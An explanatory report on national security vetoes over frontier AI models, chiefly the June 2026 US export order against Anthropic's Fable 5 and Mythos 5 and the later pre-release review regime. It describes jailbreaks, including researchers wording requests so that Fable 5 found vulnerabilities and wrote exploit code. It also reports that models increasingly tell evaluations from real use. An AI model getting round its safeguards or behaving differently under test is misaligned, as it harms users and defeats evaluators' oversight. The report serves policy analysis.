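# National security vetoes over AI systems and the case for shared international standards

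## What is a national security veto over an AI system?

A national security veto over an AI system is one government's power to stop or restrict the system's release, sale or use on security grounds without other governments' consent. The word "veto" is loose because no vote takes place, but it fits because a single refusal is enough, even when the system's users live in dozens of other countries. The usual fear is that a system might help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon.

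The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to describe models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Familiar examples are Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The frontier is hard to define in a rule because it moves, so officials have used proxies. One American rule of January 2025 set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations during training, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of export controls on AI. Britain's testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose models by training compute and by how accessible it expected them to be, and said it hoped to find a more rigorous method.

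### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. With hosted access, a company keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. Every request passes through the company's systems, so the company can filter requests, keep records, close accounts and switch the model off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), for instance, mentions that the company keeps customer data for 30 days, which lets it study attempts to defeat that model's safeguards.

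The alternative is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download and run the open-weight model, and the developer no longer sees what people ask of it. The download includes any safeguards the developer trained into the model, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes these as relatively easy to remove. It therefore recommends testing such models before release to see how dangerous deliberate retraining could make them.

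Whether a government can withdraw an AI model depends on whether a company hosts it or its weights have been published. To withdraw a hosted model, an official needs to reach only one company. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an administrative order can do this at any time, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy for customers. Withdrawing published weights would mean finding every copy, many of them abroad. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, summarizes the problem as "no undo button".

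The Chinese model Kimi K3 shows how brief the chance to intervene can be. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released it on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. For about eleven days the weights could still have been withheld, but only by someone in China. TechInformed reported that Moonshot then published them under a licence that lets other firms run the model on their own infrastructure.

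Governments can still restrict access to an open-weight model after its release, even though nobody can recall it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory can hold. Most people will therefore use the model through a company's servers, and a government can give orders to companies in its territory. The producing country can also withhold the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski note that states which treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against US restrictions remain exposed to a change of policy in Beijing.

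### Four kinds of block

A block on release stops a model from reaching the public, or delays it. For an open-weight model, it is the only block that covers everyone. The United States moved some way towards one in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government a preview of certain highly capable models ("covered frontier models") before launch. The preview is voluntary, so on paper the order lets the government object to a launch but gives it no power to forbid one. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel doubts that this distinction will hold, because a government can also command what a company offers voluntarily.

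A government can block the supply of a model to foreigners while leaving it available at home, at least in principle. It does this through export control, which requires a government licence before anyone supplies a technology to foreigners. For example, a US order of 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it also applied to foreigners living in the United States. An export rule can cover them because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export".

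Export controls have also changed in what they cover. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, they targeted advanced chips from October 2022, then the weights of the largest closed models under the January 2025 rule, and in June 2026 the use of a model running on its maker's servers. The next administration rescinded the 2025 rule before its main obligations took effect. A control also does not have to be a public rule. The Commerce Department can tell a single company in a private letter that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these "is-informed" letters had been used fairly regularly against chip sales to China, and that the government does not publish them.

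A block on entry, by contrast, keeps foreign systems out. A government would impose one if it ordered app stores and cloud companies to drop a Chinese model, for example. The United States already does screening that could support such an order. Its testing body is assigned to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Screening alone does not keep a system out, though, and downloadable weights involve no physical shipment that customs officers could stop.

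A block on government purchasing stops public bodies from buying an AI system but still lets private customers buy it. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". (Just Security dates this to February, Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) to March.) According to Hurel, the label followed a dispute over the use of AI models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which concerned terms of use rather than a measured danger. This block is formally the mildest of the four, but it can strengthen the others because, as Hurel argues, a company in that position has little leverage to refuse when the same government asks for a "voluntary" preview.

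### What a security evaluation measures

A government that wants evidence for blocking a model can order a security evaluation, a structured test of what dangerous tasks the model can help with and how well its safeguards hold. A model can do badly on one of these measures and well on the other.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures hacking capability with narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty. It also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks with vulnerabilities, where the model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on one such range, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3 typically stalled around step 17. The best closed models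 finished the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, while Kimi K3 finished it in only one. On a second test, built from 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws.

The test conditions limit what these figures show. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 its initial foothold in the network, which was deliberately weak. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them.

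How much less depends on the safeguards, which testers assess by attempting jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. A narrow jailbreak works for a particular request or circumstance, while a universal one works for a broad range of forbidden requests. The informative measures are how long skilled testers needed to find a jailbreak and how much it unlocked. Asking only whether a model can be jailbroken is nearly useless, because every system that UK AISI had tested by the time of its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, as the UK government acknowledged when it published the findings.

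Failing to find a dangerous ability in a test is weaker evidence than finding one. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after launch.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official name changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a September 2026 presidential order told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order's patchy results. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and leads unclassified tests for cyber,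 biological and chemical dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work within Britain's science and technology ministry, testing models before and after launch and researching safeguards. By its own figures, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

CAISI gets $10 million, about an eighth as much. It has no permanent director, and its staff have begun reporting informally to the White House, according to two anonymous former officials quoted in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The center still publishes some work, although the same article reports that it no longer publishes its research. NIST's list of the center's work includes draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do. But in August Congress started asking why the center's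 reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped appearing.

Ministers and departments hold the power to block a model. CAISI's published list of tasks includes no such power, and UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation. The technology trade association techUK (2024) noted that UK AISI did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

### Method, threshold and decision

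That difference between testing and blocking matters to the argument about international standards, because people who call for "shared standards" can mean different things. They may want a shared test method, with the same tasks run under the same conditions and scored the same way. They may want a shared threshold, an agreed result that requires some action. Or they may want a shared decision, so that one verdict binds every participating government.

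Evaluators from the UK and the US used a shared method to test Kimi K3 and issued joint findings, which NIST published as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Each government remained free to decide how to respond to the findings.

Suppose the two governments had also agreed on a threshold, under which any model that completed the simulated attack in at least two of ten attempts would call for restrictions. Kimi K3 succeeded once, so it would fall below the threshold. But with only ten attempts, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so a second run of the same test could easily produce two or more successes. A usable threshold therefore requires agreement on the number of attempts, whether safeguards are on or off, and how much extra software evaluators may build to help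 the model.

Even a perfect threshold would leave the decision open unless the governments had also agreed on what to do when a model crosses it. One might ban the model while the other allowed it under closer monitoring. A government that had fully adopted the common test could also block a model that passed, citing intelligence it would not share. A country can therefore adopt a shared method and keep its veto, though it gives up the freedom to measure however it pleases, and an order that contradicts a published joint result is harder to defend. A shared threshold constrains the government further, because it would be expected to explain why it blocked a model on the safe side of the line, but only a binding shared decision removes the veto.

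Most existing cooperation concerns evaluation methods. The AI Security Institute reported that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice for evaluations. Agreement on thresholds is further off. The *Singapore Consensus* lists defining "clear, operationalizable red lines" among its research priorities, which suggests that much of that work remains. The American threshold for covered frontier models is classified, as Hurel points out, so foreign governments that have not seen it cannot adopt it.

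Secrecy limits the sharing of methods too. When the UK government introduced its institute, it argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Foreign testers are also dealing with American colleagues who are advocates as well as scientists. NIST lists among the American testers' duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure US dominance of international standards.

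Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts another's test results or approvals in place of its own. Accepting test results saves a country from repeating the tests. Accepting approvals goes much further, because it gives the other country part of the decision.

### What the dispute is about

A unilateral measure is one that a single government takes alone, while a multilateral measure rests on agreement among several. Fragmentation means that countries apply different and partly incompatible rules or tests to the same AI systems. Unilateral action makes fragmentation more likely but is not the same thing, since ten governments could each decide alone and all use the same test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes national rules and multilateral arrangements growing at the same time.

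The parties agree on more than the word "veto" suggests, but they disagree over who should decide and on what evidence. Anthropic, which was subject to the June order, says governments should be able to block unsafe deployments if they act under a statute, follow a transparent process and rely on technical facts. Hurel, who wants shared standards for access, accepts that frontier models deserve some security attention and that parts of any review may have to stay classified.

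Supporters of a national veto argue that a government is responsible for its own people's safety, often knows things it cannot tell its allies, and must be able to act before they all agree. The case for shared standards is that the same models are used in many countries, so separate decisions based on unpublished criteria cut off allies without warning and push them towards substitutes, including open-weight models that no government can recall.

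## What happened when the United States cut off two AI models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find software flaws before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its filter blocked answers in high-risk areas such as biology or hacking and, in most cases, passed the question to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in these safeguards.

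Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior administration officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way past them. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, uses reports from several outlets to piece together what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company said that officials gave it 90 minutes to pull the model. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and that night it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, but only for government-approved organisations. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July.

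### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's letter told Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. According to the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, "foreign person" covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, along with organisations incorporated elsewhere. A French engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable 5 under the order, while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

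Anthropic had no reliable way to tell American users from foreign ones. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used the model. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and an address shows only a rough location, not citizenship. Serving only American companies would not have solved the problem either, because they employ foreigners. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic could apply for licences through a Commerce Department website, but it needed them before it supplied the models.

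Anthropic chose to comply by shutting both models down worldwide, though it is hard to see what else it could have done that evening. The company's own foreign employees were among those who lost access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that barring such staff from the model might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while testing the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

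### What Amazon found, and how much it mattered

Most public information about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June. By its account, the researchers worded their requests in a way that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and no exploit code.

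Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its filters block to leave a wide margin around anything dangerous.

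These are the company's own tests, but outside specialists reached similar conclusions. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* said one oddity of the decision was that the capabilities in the Amazon report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. About 100 security professionals, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. In the letter, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, they wrote that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good".

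The comparison with weaker models does not fully answer the government's worry. It shows that anyone with an ordinary model could have found the particular flaws in the report, but not what a more determined user might have got out of Fable 5 with the same technique or a better one. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability, and CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that serious jailbreaks were imminent. Nolan relays a related reason that an administration official gave Axios for leaving other companies' models alone, which was that they had not reached Mythos's level of capability. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could repeat Amazon's demonstration, because bypassing its safeguards would unlock less capability.

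David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", gave the fullest account of the government's case in June. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed export controls after Amodei refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate and that the controls were a last resort. The source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received no earlier communication of a national security threat. Both accounts could be accurate if the hours of calls all took place after Jassy's warning, but in that case the company had only about a day to respond.

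Officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report based on unnamed sources. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If the suspicion was right, it would greatly strengthen the case for acting within hours, but nobody has published anything to support it.

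Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that job belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

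CAISI's opinion is therefore important, but the account of it comes from Anthropic, which says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If this is right, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government had found inadequate. The two judgements can be reconciled, because a tester rates how hard a safeguard is to break, while an official deciding on an export control must also consider how much damage a breach would cause. But without CAISI's own findings, outsiders cannot tell whether it advised in favour of the order, advised against it, or had no say.

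### The South Korean telecommunications company

According to a rival account, the trouble began earlier. On 15 June the Washington Post reported, citing two anonymous White House officials, that the administration had been considering export controls on the models for several weeks (summarised in the Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*). Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive early access to Mythos, and later added about 50 more. White House officials told the Post that this went beyond what the government had approved, according to Financial News (2026).

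One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company, which Wired later identified as SK Telecom. US officials believed it had ties to China. Tom's Hardware, following Wired, reports that the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access and Anthropic did so immediately, and that nobody threatened export controls at that point. *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, in The Asia Business Daily, cites the Post's reporting that the episode nonetheless damaged officials' confidence in Anthropic's ability to manage sensitive technology.

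SK Telecom's alleged ties to China look slight. It earned about $1.9 million there in 2024 and had seven employees in the country. The worry seems to be about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. But one of those companies, the chipmaker SK hynix, received access to Mythos in the same expansion. SK Telecom says the anonymous claims "lack verified facts", and all three of South Korea's big operators have denied any connection with the export controls.

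This account and the one about Amazon could both be true. Wired describes the two concerns as compounding each other, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. The Korean episode would also help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to chosen partners. A loss of trust in how Anthropic chose those partners would be a more natural reason to restrict that model than a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards. This explanation is an inference, and it rests on anonymous officials. Lutnick may instead have wanted to cover both versions of one underlying model.

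### The earlier quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the administration were already fighting in court over the Defense Department's decision to label the company a "supply-chain risk". The department did so after Anthropic refused contract terms allowing the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes". The department relied on a procurement statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) names in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington.

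Judges have disagreed about the label. A divided panel of that appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In August 2026 a judge ruled that the Pentagon's ban was unlawful (Dent, 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*).

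Whether this quarrel influenced the June order is unknown. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls and said they proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the last week of June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model to only a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to. This later release suggests that officials were not interested only in Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a legal order with penalties attached.

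### Is sending a prompt an export?

Lawyers who wrote about the order in its first days had to guess at its legal basis, because the government had not released the letter. Just Security assumed that Commerce had used a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and it shows a different basis. Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter and cited two authorities for it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets them out:

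- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets it require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

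The published letter also resolves a contradiction between news reports. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, wrote that he had warned of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The letter cites that risk as its legal ground but omits the facts behind it.

The second authority fits the order badly because it concerns particular users in particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to almost every foreigner. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground "without precedent". The first authority raises a procedural question. On 18 June, four members of the House, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions, published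 by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). One was whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one.

Both authorities also rest on the assumption that using a model over the internet can count as exporting it. If a Canadian developer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the model runs on a server in the United States and sends back text. The weights stay on the server, and only the answer leaves the country. If the same developer sends the prompt while visiting San Jose on a temporary visa, nothing crosses a border, and Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a release of "technology" or source code.

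The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a prompt and its answer are not such a release. In a 2016 rule, the export control bureau explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because neither reveals the underlying technology. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. The bureau had also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on people abroad who use software running on someone else's computers. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau consistently held that such use is not an export unless technology or source code is also transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when it sent the letter to Anthropic.

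Commerce could reply that access might give away the technology after all, because a rival laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This technique is known as distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of using it. The essay responds by comparing distillation with reverse engineering of ordinary software. Programmers can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing a finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

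Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter was public, thought the government's position more plausible and distinguished three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them. Some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another controlled item. Rozenshtein considered the third candidate, access to the running model, the most doubtful.

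The argument about answers is the government's best way around the problem of release, because every answer plainly reaches the user. But it covers only dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, so the legal argument would again depend on the disputed jailbreak. The letter does not include this argument. It lists the two models as the controlled items, without mentioning their answers or specifying which other controlled items the models help to develop or use.

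The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle the point by letting the bureau regulate remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. The bill is evidence for their reading but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

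Based on the published text, Commerce had a reasonable case for controlling who at Anthropic could handle the model weights, but a weak case for controlling who could send prompts.

### The lawsuit that no court decided

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington; Anthropic was not a party. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the judge to strike down the order, and planned to request a suspension of the order during the case. The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer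 Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also argued that the model's output was "informational material", which the second statute protects.

Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled on whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce could use the same theory again.

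### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter also exempted foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Because the government was now approving whole organisations, Anthropic no longer had to check each user's nationality, which had been the difficulty on 12 June. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners "at any time" (Axios,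 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026) and left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, based on commitments from Anthropic. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the company agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

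In its own, more specific post that day, Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its engineers working alongside the testers. It said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would help develop a voluntary industry security standard, including a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Some of this continued earlier work, since the company had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years.

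Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

It is unclear which of these changes persuaded the government. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not explain what had reduced those risks. Foreigners regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July along with everyone else, and Axios could not establish what Anthropic had done about the original concern over foreigners using it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional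 policymaking".

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward under an officially voluntary review process. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

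## How does the United States review new models before release?

The United States reviews new frontier models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. The first draft asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release, according to Politico reporting summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump postponed signing that draft in May, and the final version asks for up to 30 days.

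### What the order asks for

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test and a voluntary procedure around it. As set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmarking process, which measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The process also sets the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.
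2. A developer with a new model can ask the government whether it meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model. In effect, a model is covered if it scores above a secret threshold on a secret test. The test concerns only hacking, so the order's wording would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

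The 30-day window ends when trusted partners receive the model, and the public may have to wait longer. If a company hands over a model on 1 March, officials can examine it until 31 March, and then the partners get it. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves. It also doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find, and it includes no step at which the government can refuse a release.

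Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer covers only powers that section 3 itself might have created. Section 5 preserves any authority agencies hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department claimed to be using such an authority when it restricted the Anthropic models. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so if officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not rely on the order in court to get it back.

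### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 five weeks before the agencies had finished writing the review procedure. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said that it did not want government control over early access to become the norm for model launches.

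In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials received a list and took no action. However, 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, wrote that officials had to approve access one customer at a time.

The government's own records support the stronger version. In October, a lawsuit required it to describe documents it was refusing to release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which includes 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and the latest from 17 September. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer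 lists submitted to the White House cyber office. It therefore seems that companies routinely submit their customers' names and officials reply with the ones they have cleared.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that roughly 100 organisations had access by early August, but the government had published no criteria for joining them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the system was "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance (reprinted by PYMNTS).

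The restriction lasted about two weeks. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The evidence that officials controlled the broad launch is weaker than the evidence that they cleared the early customers. It consists of Axios's report and Altman's statement that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. Both are consistent with the government giving permission, or with OpenAI choosing to wait until officials were comfortable.

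### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as telling Axios that being unclassified did not "mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

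On 4 August staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review the framework's text. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. But officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, and a month later they were essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on gaps in the framework. Semafor noted that companies the White House had not invited might have to decide whether to opt in to rules they had never seen.

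What outsiders know of the contents comes from people who attended or received briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the August meeting gives the fullest account:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of those conditions.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
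- Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- The sources could not say whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The answer matters to bodies such as UK AISI that test American models.

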